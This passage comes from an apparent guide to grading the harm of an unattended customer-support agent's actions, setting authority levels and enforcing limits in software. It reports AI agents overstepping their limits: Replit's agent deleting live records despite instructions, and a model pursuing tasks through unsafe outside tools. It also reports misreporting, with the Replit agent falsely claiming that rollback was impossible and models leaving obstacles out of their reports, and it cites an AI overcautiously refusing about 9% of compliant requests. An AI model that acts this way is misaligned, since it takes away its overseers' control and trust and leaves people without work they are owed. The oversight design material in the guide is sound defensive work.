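Recovery deadlines can also pass while nobody is at work. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before many businesses reopened. Other storage products allow less time. Lenovo's *Protection against accidental volume deletion* describes a default of at least 12 hours, and NetApp's *How to recover a SolidFire volume from the Deleted list* gives eight. If the shop's agent deleted something at 10 p.m. under an eight-hour limit, the loss would become permanent at 6 a.m., three hours before any staff arrived.

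The undo period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. Crane noticed within minutes, because his whole service had lost its data. A customer whose account the shop deletes by mistake may not find out until they next try to log in, which could be months later. An undo period of two days would be plenty for Crane but would rarely help that customer.

Reach is usually easier to estimate. A wrong reply affects one customer, while a wrong change to the returns policy affects everyone who reads it. The grade should reflect how many people a single mistake affects. An agent might repeat that mistake all night, but limits on frequency and running totals can deal with that. Including repetition in the grade would make almost every common action look dangerous.

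Mistakes that outsiders see are often worse, because people may act on them before the shop can correct them, as Jake Moffatt did with a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot. Outsiders can also reveal errors, but not reliably, since a customer who would probably complain about getting $20 too little may not mention getting $20 too much.

Someone should test the answers about whether each action can be undone, ideally by restoring a copy. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin computing lecture, describes a July 2025 incident at SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Replit's coding agent erased live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies despite repeated instructions to make no changes. It then claimed that rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. An agent's claim that something is safe to delete needs checking too.

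The grade leaves out how likely a mistake is because that can change with every new model or set of instructions, while the effect of deleting an account stays the same. The team therefore does not have to regrade every action after each update. This choice is debatable, since a common $40 error can cost more over a year than a rare $400 one, but the team can still consider likelihood when it chooses an authority level.

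### Where two graders would disagree

Published scales save a team from inventing its own, but they still require a lot of judgment to apply. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also proceeds with medium-risk actions, but an operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval.

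UT Austin's lecture sorts agent actions into five tiers. The first two, observing and making reversible local changes, are automatic. Reversible changes to shared resources require a notification. A person must approve each exact action that has consequences outside the organisation, such as sending an email. For destructive or irreversible actions, the lecture proposes approval by two people or a "break-glass" procedure, which is an emergency override with stronger identity checks and a later review.

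The next table applies both scales to the shop. The placements are illustrative, since neither source discusses these actions.

| Shop action | AWS | UT Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Autonomous | Observe, so automatic |
| Send a delivery date | Autonomous if the grader looks at risk, approval if the grader looks at reversibility | External, so approval |
| Change the address on an unshipped order | Notify or approval | Notify if staff can still change it back, approval once the parcel leaves |
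| Pay a $40 refund | Notify or approval | External, so approval |
| Delete an account and its data | Approval | Two people or break-glass |

AWS's scale has no obvious place for an action that is both minor and permanent, so two careful graders could disagree about how to grade sending a delivery date. Sending the wrong date is a small problem, but nobody can unsend it, and AWS requires approval for anything irreversible. UT Austin's tiers require approval for emails. If the shop applied that rule literally, the replies to 400 tickets would be waiting for approval every morning. The rule makes more sense for the lecture's own examples, such as publishing students' grades.

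One grader might see little harm in looking up an order, while another, thinking about privacy, objects that the agent will probably put what it reads into a reply. They would be grading different actions. Listing reading an address and sending it to someone as separate entries would settle the disagreement without changing either scale.

Other disagreements are about facts. If one grader thinks the shop can take back a refund and the other does not, the payments engineer can find out. Until then, the shop should use the worse grade, because a grade that is too harsh causes a delay rather than the loss of somebody's data. When the graders agree on the facts but disagree about how much a wrong delivery date matters, the head of support should decide, because that person is responsible for the losses.

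AWS's tiers and UT Austin's both tie the harm of an action to a particular control. A team with nobody on duty should grade the harm separately from choosing the control. "Notify" works as a control only if an operator could step in, and nobody will read a notification sent to the shop at 2 a.m. until morning. The action does the same harm whether or not an operator is there, so its grade should stay the same.

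### Lowering a grade by redesign

Making an action reversible can lower its harm grade. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, records such a change after the PocketOS deletion. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its dashboard, but it destroyed them immediately if they were deleted through the API. It extended the same 48 hours to the API. An agent could still send the same request that erased the PocketOS database, but the customer would now have two days to reverse the deletion.

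Before this change, deleting a volume deserved a different grade depending on whether someone used the dashboard or the API. An inventory should therefore record the route whenever it affects whether or how the action can be undone. This is easy to overlook because the person compiling the list will probably try the dashboard, while the agent will probably use the API.

Deleting a volume and wiping a volume need separate grades, even though they sound like one action. On 7 May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* having replaced a production volume by accident. The reply on Railway's forum was that a volume the customer had wiped instead of deleting could not be recovered. Railway's *Backups* also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab's claim that the incident cannot happen again is therefore too broad if it means that customers can no longer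 lose a database in one step.

Another kind of redesign holds a change back until a person applies it. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, posted in May, the customer danniel-porto (2026) believed that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database. An automated reply pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed the removal as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's agent stages destructive operations for the user to review. Staging prevents the loss altogether, but at night the change would have to wait until someone was available to apply it.

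A delay can make account deletion less dangerous. When a customer asks to close an account, the agent could deactivate it and schedule the deletion for 14 days later. The shop would email a cancellation link to the address already on file, so that an impostor could not delete someone else's account without the owner being told. At two requests a night, about 28 accounts would be waiting at any time. However, the shop would keep data for longer than the customer wanted and would still have to meet any legal deadline, and a customer whose account the agent deactivates by mistake may be locked out until morning.

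Changing a delivery address could become safer in a similar way. If couriers collect parcels at 7 a.m. and staff start at 9 a.m., nobody can correct a bad change before the parcel leaves. Holding only the changed orders until the next collection would give staff time to check them, but those customers would wait an extra day.

The shop cannot repair a disclosure this way, because nobody can make the recipient forget an address. It can only limit what the agent can reveal, for example by having the lookup tool return the delivery status without the address.

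### The shop's graded actions

The shop uses four grades of harm. Low means staff can easily correct the mistake and nobody suffers a serious loss. Medium means a modest loss to the shop or one customer that the shop can make good. High means a large loss, or irreversible harm to one customer. Severe means serious harm to many customers or to the shop's ability to trade.

The entries below are invented. They assume that the lookup tool lets the agent write its own queries against the entire order database. They also assume that the shop has added the 14-day deactivation but has not yet removed immediate deletion or started holding orders with changed addresses.

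| Action | Intended? | Who can undo it, and until when | Reach | When a mistake shows | Do outsiders see it? | Harm grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order that a ticket concerns | Yes | Nothing to undo unless the agent passes it on | One customer | Perhaps never | No | Low |
| Send the customer tracking details from the order | Yes | Staff can send a correction from 9 a.m. | One customer | Within days | Yes | Low |
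| Promise a refund or an exception to policy | No | Staff can withdraw it, but the shop may have to honour it | One customer | When the customer asks for it | Yes | Medium |
| Refund up to $100 to the original payment method | Yes | Nobody, unless the customer agrees to repay | One customer, $40 on average | Within days if too small; at an accounts check if too large | Yes | Medium |
| Refund more than $100 | No, draft only | Nobody, unless the customer agrees to repay | One customer, up to the price of the order | Same as for smaller refunds | Yes | High |
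| Change the address on an unshipped order | Yes | Staff, but couriers collect two hours before they arrive | One parcel | When the customer complains | Yes | Medium |
| Deactivate an account for 14 days before deletion | Yes | Staff or the customer, within 14 days | One customer | When the customer reads the email or logs in | Yes | Medium |
| Delete an account and its data immediately | No, since the redesign | Nobody | One customer | At the next login, perhaps months later | Yes | High |
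| Send a customer's address to someone else | No | Nobody | One customer | Perhaps never | Yes | High |
| Copy the customer list to an outside address | No | Nobody | Every customer | Perhaps never | Yes | Severe |
| Change or delete orders throughout the database | No | Engineers, from the last backup, losing any later orders | The whole shop | Within hours | Yes | Severe |

Both severe actions are possible because of the database connection behind the lookup tool, which the shop added so the agent could answer questions about late parcels. A replacement tool that could return only the order belonging to the ticket would allow neither action, and would make it much harder for the agent to send a customer's address to the wrong person.

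## Choose an authority level for each action

A harm grade measures how bad a mistake would be, but the shop needs more than that to decide what the agent may do. Paying a small refund and changing a delivery address are both graded medium, yet the shop might let the agent do one overnight and leave the other until morning. The decision also depends on how often the agent gets the action wrong, how well a person would check it, and what the customer loses by waiting.

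### Five levels and their costs

| Authority level | What happens overnight | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The agent cannot take the action | Customers who need it get no help, and staff start from nothing |
| Prepare only | The agent writes a draft, and a person later carries out the action with their own access | Delay, plus staff time to check the draft and do the work |
| Wait for approval | The agent proposes one exact action, and software carries it out only if a person consents | Delay, staff time to check, and the chance that the facts change in the meantime |
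| Act within limits | The agent acts alone inside bounds that software checks | Mistakes up to the limits, and delay for cases beyond them |
| Act freely | The agent acts alone, however large or frequent the action | Every mistake, with no ceiling |

The customer waits until morning under both "prepare only" and "wait for approval". Under "prepare only", staff pay each refund themselves, so the agent needs no payment key. Under "wait for approval", however, the software around the agent holds a working key, so a fault or theft could lead to payments that nobody approved.

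"Wait for approval" also has to mean that nothing happens if nobody answers, and some products work differently. *Set Human Oversight*, a guide from HiveMQ, which sells software for connecting industrial machines, describes a "supervised" lane for an agent's actions. Under the default settings, the agent asks a person, waits five minutes, and goes ahead if nobody replies. That gives an operator on a staffed factory floor time to object, but at 2 a.m. in the shop, the agent would in effect be acting freely after a five-minute pause. HiveMQ advises using such a timeout only for actions that are acceptable to run without approval, and otherwise alerting someone on call or running the agent only in staffed hours.

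### From underwater robots to AI agents

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles whose remote operators could leave part of the job to a computer. They described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In the condensed version that later writers usually quote, at level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, much like HiveMQ's supervised lane.

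Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than he expected. One weakness of a single scale is that most systems do several jobs. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore asked which functions of a system to automate and how far. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. For example, the shop's agent could gather and analyse the facts of every claim by itself, while staff pay the large claims. The three researchers also judged a design partly by its effect on the people who use it, including whether it makes them complacent.

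In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) apply the idea to current agents and define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate all five with one research agent, keeping its model, tools and assignment the same. An operator plans the research and calls on the agent for help. With an approver, the agent plans and works alone, stopping only for things such as a missing password or a consequential step. An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot steer it. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, because the same agent can work at any of these levels.

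An unattended run rules out most of these roles, because nobody is there to operate the agent, collaborate with it or advise it. That leaves approver and observer. If the shop chose approver for the whole agent, 400 replies would wait until someone arrived at nine. If it chose observer, the agent could delete accounts unchecked while that person was asleep.

Feng and colleagues partly avoid this problem at the approver level, where the user can say in advance which actions need approval. With graded authority, the user does this for every action. The agent also does not have to recognise consequential actions as they arise, a task that Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved difficulty.

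### Actions the law reserves for people

The shop can weigh costs for most actions, but not for those where the law requires a person. It should set those aside first.

In Europe the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. According to the text in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or explicitly consented to by the person. Even then the company must protect the person's rights, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* mentions the right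 to have a human intervene.

This rule may change. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Article 22 is still in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The European Commission has proposed loosening the EU version. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the proposal, argues that it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft compromise between the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will not begin until its members agree theirs. For now, a shop with EU customers should work from the existing text.

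A $40 refund may well be too small to count as a significant effect, and a customer is unlikely to object to it. A final refusal is more likely to cause trouble, especially if it denies something the customer is legally owed, such as the deletion of their data. A cautious shop could let the agent grant requests but send every refusal to a person. HiveMQ suggests that where rules require a recorded human decision, the software should reject the action if nobody responds in time. That stops the agent from acting, but if the shop then tells the customer "no", the software has refused the request without a person deciding. The shop should keep the request open until a person decides.

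Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, but not ordinary shop refunds. The article does not require a person to approve every action, though it is hard to see how a company could comply with a run that nobody watches and nobody can stop.

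Companies have more time to prepare than the Act first gave them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to changes to the AI rules in June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) lists 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for the high-risk duties. A company that wants an agent to take part in dismissals should also check the employment law wherever its staff work. In the United States, this law can differ by state, and California has its own rules on automated employment decisions.

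### When approval is worth its cost

For the remaining actions, the shop can compare the harm that approval prevents with the cost of review. Let p be the chance that the agent gets the action wrong and H the harm in dollars if it does. Let q be the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review, including the customer's wait.

Without approval, the expected loss per action is p × H. With approval, the reviewer still misses some mistakes, which cost p × (1 − q) × H on average, and every review costs c whether or not it finds anything. Approval is therefore cheaper when

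p × (1 − q) × H + c < p × H

which simplifies to

p × q × H > c

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents per action. Suppose the shop's reviewers catch half of all mistakes and each review costs $2: $1 for two minutes of staff time at $30 an hour and $1 for the customer's wait. The figures in the next table are all invented. The $5,000 is meant to cover lost purchase records, lost store credit and a possible legal claim.

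| | Refund | Account deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (p) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harm of a mistake (H) | $40 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss without approval (p × H) | $0.80 | $25.00 |
| Loss that approval prevents (p × q × H) | $0.40 | $12.50 |
| Cost of approval (c) | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Decision | Let it run | Make it wait |

If staff approved all 60 refunds, the shop would spend $120 a night to prevent $24 of losses. Even at the 5% error rate assumed when the shop compared its drafting and paying agents, approval would cost $2 per refund and prevent only $1 of losses. Approval would save money only if the error rate were above 10%.

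Reviewers also sometimes refuse valid actions, and the formula has no separate term for this mistake. If staff refuse 3% of valid refunds, and each of these refusals costs $20 in complaints and lost business, that adds about $0.60 to the cost of a review. This strengthens the case against requiring approval for refunds.

The answer for account deletion depends much more on the reviewer. If the shop's staff caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, approval would prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.136 × $5,000, or $3.40 per deletion. That is more than $2, so approval would still pass the test. But $21.60 of the original $25 expected loss would remain. At two requests a night, the shop would lose an average of more than $15,000 a year to mistakes that its staff had approved.

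A better reviewer would reduce the expected loss, and so would the 14-day delay before deletion, because it gives customers time to cancel mistaken deletions. Suppose customers notice and cancel 80% of them, at a cost of $50 each in inconvenience. The expected loss is then 0.005 × (0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $5,000), or $5.20 per request, compared with $23.60 for approval by the weak reviewer, including the $2 review. If customers caught only half of the mistakes, the expected loss with the delay would still be only about $12.63.

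The shop can still ask a person to approve the permanent deletion at the end of the 14 days. The customer has already been waiting, so the review costs only $1 of staff time. The mistakes that customers missed account for an expected loss of $5 per request. A reviewer who catches half of them saves $2.50, while one who catches 13.6% saves $0.68, which is less than the review costs. The approval is therefore worthwhile only if staff compare the original request with the account before approving the deletion. They have time to do that because there are only about two deletions a day. No longer having to approve 60 refunds a night may also reduce their approval fatigue.

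### Where expected cost fails

The shop often won't know p, but it can rearrange the formula to find the error rate above which approval is worthwhile, c ÷ (q × H). For a refund this is 10%, or six mistakes in a night of 60, and the shop would notice a rate like that within a week if someone checked the payments. For an immediate deletion it is 0.08%, or one mistake in 1,250 deletions, which would take 625 nights to reach at two requests a night. The shop could go a year without a mistake and still not know whether its error rate was below 0.08%. If the shop can't estimate p in a reasonable time and H is large, it should choose the stricter level.

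Asking the agent how sure it is does not solve this. HiveMQ lets a team run an action autonomously only when the model's reported confidence is high enough, such as 0.95. That number may help sort routine cases, but a model that has confused two customers may still report high confidence because it hasn't detected the error. Even if the 95% were perfectly accurate, the agent would make one mistake in 20 actions, more than 60 times the error rate at which requiring approval for an immediate deletion becomes worthwhile.

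Averages also don't show the risk of many mistakes happening together. If each refund independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the shop loses $48 on an average night, and fewer than one night in 500 would have more than five wrong refunds. Suppose instead that the agent is normally perfect, but on one night in 50 it misreads a new returns policy and gets all 60 refunds wrong. The error rate is still 2% and the average loss is still $48, but the bad night costs $2,400. Reviewers' mistakes can happen together too. A reviewer who believes the first false complaint may well approve the next 20, so review could fail on a night when many refunds are wrong.

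Some losses are too large to judge by their average. Suppose that on each ticket there is a one in 10 million chance that the agent copies the customer list to an outsider, which would do $10 million of harm. The expected loss is $1 a ticket, so by the formula even a perfect reviewer would not be worth $2. But the shop handles 146,000 tickets a year, which makes the chance of such a leak about 1.5% a year. A large insurer might accept those odds on one of many policies. The shop would go out of business after one leak, so it could not rely on leak-free years to offset the loss.

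Customers would also bear much of that $10 million. If the shop counts only its own losses, it will underestimate H, because bankruptcy limits how much it can pay. H should include harm to other people. The shop should forbid the agent from taking any action graded as severe harm, whatever the formula gives.

### Limits on single actions and on totals

A low cap on each refund doesn't make it safe to let the agent pay them. If the agent pays one refund on each of 400 tickets in a night, the $100 cap in the shop's refund record would permit $40,000, and a $50 cap would still permit $20,000. Lowering the cap further would make more customers wait and still leave a large total at risk.

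The nightly total of $3,000 does limit the loss, even if every refund is wrong, so the shop depends less on its guess about p. The shop can choose the total by looking at what it refunds on an ordinary night and the most it is prepared to lose. Sixty refunds averaging $40 come to $2,400, so $3,000 leaves room for 15 more. With a total of $2,400, the agent would reach the limit on about half of all nights and leave honest customers waiting.

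How the software counts payments matters as much as the limit. If each ticket starts a separate run and the $3,000 limit applies to each run, 400 runs could in principle pay out $1.2 million. If the count resets at midnight, the agent could pay $3,000 before midnight and another $3,000 before staff arrive. The shop should keep one count for all runs and reset it when staff come in.

A nightly total can also leave later customers waiting. Someone who finds a complaint that always works could use up the night's $3,000 with 30 refunds of $100. A limit on refunds per customer makes this harder for someone with only one account. An hourly limit of $500 would stop a burst of refunds at 10 p.m. from using up the whole night's money.

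Actions that don't involve money need a limit on their total as well. The shop normally gets about two requests a night to close an account, so it could let the agent deactivate up to five accounts a night. A sixth request might be genuine, but a sudden run of them more likely means that the agent is misreading tickets or that someone is attacking the shop.

HiveMQ recommends choosing an action's lane by the widest effect it can have, not its typical effect. When one tool can have both narrow and wide effects, HiveMQ recommends asking for approval only in the wide cases. The shop's $100 refund threshold already works this way.

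### Harmless steps that combine

Limits on each kind of action don't catch harm that comes from combining two kinds. Suppose a customer asks the agent to send an unshipped $90 order to a new address. Two weeks later they complain that the parcel never reached the old address, and the agent refunds them. Both actions are within their limits, but the customer now has the goods and the money. The shop could prevent this by sending refund claims to staff whenever the agent has changed the order's address.

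One permitted action can also remove the protection on another. The 14-day delay before deletion works because the cancellation link goes to the email address on file. If the shop later gave the agent a tool for changing email addresses, an impostor could request a new email address one night and a deletion the next, and the cancellation link would go to the impostor. A simple rule would be to refuse any deactivation for 30 days after an email address changes.

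The shop can find many of these combinations by going through its permitted actions in pairs. Five permitted actions make 10 pairs, or 20 if order matters, which the shop can review in an afternoon. When a pair does more harm than either action alone, the shop should add it to the inventory as a separate action with its own harm grade and authority level.

This method can miss a longer chain that is harmful even though every pair in it looks safe, and the number of chains grows too quickly for anyone to read them all. That is another reason to forbid severe outcomes directly. For example, a rule that no customer data may leave the shop's systems except in a reply to that customer covers chains nobody has thought of.

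### Authority passed to other agents

An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent. The shop's agent might start a helper to investigate late parcels, or contact a courier company's agent to make a claim. If the shop has set levels only for the first agent, a helper with its own tools could do things the first agent isn't allowed to do.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another AI agent. This is useful for describing systems with several agents, but it allows one agent to act as another's approver. The shop should not count that as approval, which in its scheme always means a person's consent. Otherwise the support agent could start a helper and approve the helper's request to delete an account while everyone is asleep.

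A helper should have no more authority than the agent that started it, and usually less. A helper that only investigates parcels needs to read tracking data but doesn't need to pay refunds. If it does need to pay them, its payments should count towards the same nightly total, because ten helpers with separate $3,000 limits could pay out $30,000.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that limits agents to the authority of the person they work for. Scientists use it to run large computations on shared computers, and it passes their messages to specialist agents, such as one that diagnoses failed jobs. Every agent and every job it submits runs under the scientist's identity. The operators of the shared computers can therefore see whom each agent is working for, and switching to another agent does not provide more access than the scientist has.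 Approval controls cover actions that change something. The evidence comes from case studies, which show these mechanisms working as designed but do not test them against an agent trying to get around them.

An agent that runs as a person cannot exceed that person's authority, but it may still have far more than its task requires. If the shop's agent ran as the head of support, it could pay refunds of $500. For reading orders, it is better to run the agent as the customer who sent the ticket. The agent and its helpers can then see only what that customer can see when logged in, so they cannot look up a stranger's address.

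The shop has less control over agents that belong to other companies. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, so that other developers and agents could check it. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings would require a new certificate. These certificates are only a proposal, and the shop could not tell from one level for a whole agent whether the courier's agent may promise compensation. Until it has something more specific, the shop should treat messages from outside agents as it treats messages from customers. Outside agents can give the shop's agent information or make requests, but they cannot raise its authority.

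### The shop's levels

The levels below follow from the invented figures. The level for changing an address depends on the value of the order. Holding a parcel for a day so that staff can check the change is reasonable for an expensive order, but for a cheap one it would annoy customers more than it protects them.

| Action | Authority level | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order that a ticket concerns | Act freely | None |
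| Send the customer tracking details from the order | Act freely | None |
| Promise a refund or an exception to policy | Forbidden | The agent may report only refunds that the payment system has confirmed |
| Refund up to $100 | Act within limits | One per order, $500 an hour and $3,000 a night, shared with any helpers; staff decide if the agent has changed the order's address |
| Refund more than $100 | Prepare only | Staff pay it from 9 a.m. |
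| Refuse a refund or a deletion request | Prepare only | The request stays open until a person decides |
| Change the address on an unshipped order of up to $100 | Act within limits | One change per order, within the same country |
| Change the address on a more expensive order | Wait for approval | The shop holds the parcel until the next collection |
| Deactivate an account for 14 days | Act within limits | Five a night, and none within 30 days of a change of email address |
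| Delete an account permanently after 14 days | Wait for approval | Staff compare the account with the original request |
| Delete an account immediately | Forbidden | None |
| Send a customer's address to someone else | Forbidden | None |
| Copy the customer list to an outside address | Forbidden | None |
| Change or delete orders throughout the database | Forbidden | None |

Writing "forbidden" beside the last two actions does not prevent them while the lookup tool keeps its old database connection.

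## Enforce the decision outside the model

The shop could instruct the agent never to touch the order database, but the database would still carry out a deletion if the agent sent one. If the shop replaced the lookup tool with the narrower one, the agent would have no way to delete other orders, even if a misreading or a cunning customer led it to try.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

A model chooses its next step based on everything in its context, including its instructions, the customer's message and its own earlier actions. An instruction only makes some steps less likely. A software limit compares the amount in a request with a stored number, so a $100 limit blocks a $140 refund whatever the customer writes.

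*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well putting rules in a model's prompt prevents violations. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, simulated tasks in which the obvious way to do what the user asked would break a rule, such as a cap on transfers. When the model had not seen the rules, it broke one in 98.5% of these tasks, a high rate because the researchers had selected requests that lead to violations. With the rules in its prompt, it still broke one in 14.8% of the tasks and in 13.2% of a second set. It also refused about 9% of the requests that complied with the rules.

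The instruction stopped most attempts, so the shop should include one. But a dishonest customer can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 14.8% chance of success, a customer who tried five times would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

An agent's recent actions can also weaken an instruction. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that sent a cloud service two email addresses it was allowed to share, then sent a restricted one. When the model had first answered two questions about room numbers instead, it refused to send the restricted address. Larger models may be less affected, but if the shop's agent handled the whole night in one run, it would reach each doubtful claim after paying dozens of valid refunds.

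Newer models do not necessarily keep to their instructions better. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was also dissatisfied with the model's reports to users about its work.

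Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model could pursue a task without asking the user for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks, and Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The shop faces the same difficulty, because an agent that gives up easily would leave many tickets unresolved until morning.

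Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to the safety card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter sibling, Sol, both models more often leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work. In early tests, they also resisted attempts to get around their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI then adjusted their refusal limits. These findings don't show that either model would overpay refunds, but if the shop's only limit is a sentence in a prompt, how well that limit holds can change whenever the shop updates its model.

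### One refund, four checks

Suppose a customer writes at 1 a.m. that a $75 parcel is late, and the agent asks to refund the $75. The request should pass four checks before the system issues the refund.

The harness receives the request first, as a tool name and a few values, such as refund, an order number and $75. It can confirm that the agent may use this tool and that the amount is no more than $100. It has to check the values too, because in the tests by Shang and colleagues, every violation used a permitted tool, so a rule that checked only tool names would have stopped none of them. But the harness can't tell from the values alone whose order it is, and a well-formed request can name someone else's order.

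Harness rules also apply only to tool calls. As UT Austin's lecture on authorization explains, a program that contacts an outside service directly bypasses the permission rules. If the shop's agent could write and run its own script, the harness might check only the command that started the script and miss any payments the script makes.

The payment service next uses the agent's credential to establish which agent is asking and which operations it may perform. An agent whose key covers only refunds cannot change a customer's saved card. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), which promotes the company's access products, describes a support agent with a general permission to change billing. A user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, and the agent issues it because the permission covers refunds of any size.

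The third check compares the refund with the shop's records. It can confirm that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket and cost $75, that the shop has not already refunded it, and that the agent has not changed its delivery address. Auth0 shows how to write such a check in OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine. In its example, the engine stores a $50 limit for the agent and refuses a $75 request. The shop's limit is $100, so its customer's refund passes.

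This check should take its facts from records, not from the agent. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks and accepts facts only from tool results and what the user has said. For refunds, the shop's check shouldn't rely on the customer's statements either, since a customer can lie about when an order arrived.

The check also has to test the nightly total and add the new payment to it in a single step. If ten runs read a total of $2,920 at the same moment and each pays $80, the shop will have spent $3,720 against a limit of $3,000.

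Last, the payment system applies its own rule. It records what the customer paid and every refund since, including those staff made by hand, so it can refuse to return more than the order cost. It has no information about the ticket, the returns policy or the changed address, but it is the most important of the four checks because it also covers requests that bypass the harness, such as those from someone who has stolen the key.

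All four checks could pass a refund for a parcel the customer has already received. If the courier has not yet recorded the delivery, nothing in the shop's records contradicts the customer's claim that the parcel hasn't arrived. The limits keep the loss from such a lie to $75.

The shop must also decide what happens when a check crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used experimental checks that let a request through if they crashed, so that faulty code would not block valid work. That is reasonable in a simulation, but overnight the shop should refuse the payment, because a crashed check might otherwise leave the agent without a limit until nine.

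### When two rules match, or none does

A permission system is a list of rules, each of which pairs a kind of request with a result, usually allow, ask or deny. When a request matches several rules, a deny rule takes precedence in both Docker's agent software and Claude Code, so adding a broad permission elsewhere can't accidentally allow a forbidden action.

The two products treat the remaining rules differently. Suppose a developer allows every command of git, a program that manages versions of code, and adds an ask rule for the git command that publishes changes. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so the allow rule matches first and the agent publishes without asking. According to UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, an ask rule in Claude Code always pauses the agent. A team that copied its rules from Claude Code to Docker's product could therefore lose this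 check.

Docker's ask rules can also stop working when someone changes the session's mode. If an agent's configuration contains "ask before publishing" and the user picks the autonomous mode, the agent publishes without asking.

The mode also determines what happens to a call that no rule covers. Docker's software first labels the call safe, destructive or unknown.

| Docker mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
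|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Restricted | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Autonomous | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Docker intends the restricted mode for unattended runs. In strict or balanced mode, an agent could stall on an unforeseen call, and in autonomous mode it would make the call. Even restricted mode needs care, because "safe" includes any tool labeled read-only, and the shop's agent could do serious harm by reading every customer's address.

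Rules that match the text of a command can miss other commands that do the same thing. UT Austin gives the example of a rule that blocks commands starting with `rm -rf`, which delete a folder and everything in it. The rule does not stop a script that deletes the same folder, or an `rm -rf` placed inside another command. A rule that keeps Claude's file-reading tool away from a user's keys also does not stop a shell command from printing them. Docker warns that its own rules are not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces on every program the agent starts. Claude Code has one too, but it is off by default. The shop's agent doesn't need a shell, so the shop can avoid the problem by not giving it one.

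### The shop's rule set

The shop's rules turn the authority levels into something software can apply. The software reads the rules from the top and stops at the first match.

| | If the agent asks to | The software will |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete an account immediately, or use the data of, or write to, anyone except the customer on the ticket | Refuse |
| 2 | Deactivate an account within 30 days of a change of email address | Refuse |
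| 3 | Refund more than $100, exceed $500 an hour or $3,000 a night, or refund an order whose address the agent has changed | Save a draft for staff |
| 4 | Change the address on an unshipped order worth more than $100, or delete an account after its 14 days | Hold for approval |
| 5 | Look up the customer's order, or send its tracking details | Allow |
| 6 | Refund the original payment method, once per order | Allow |
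| 7 | Change the address on an unshipped order, once, within the same country | Allow |
| 8 | Deactivate an account, up to five a night | Allow |
| 9 | Do anything else | Refuse and leave the ticket for staff |

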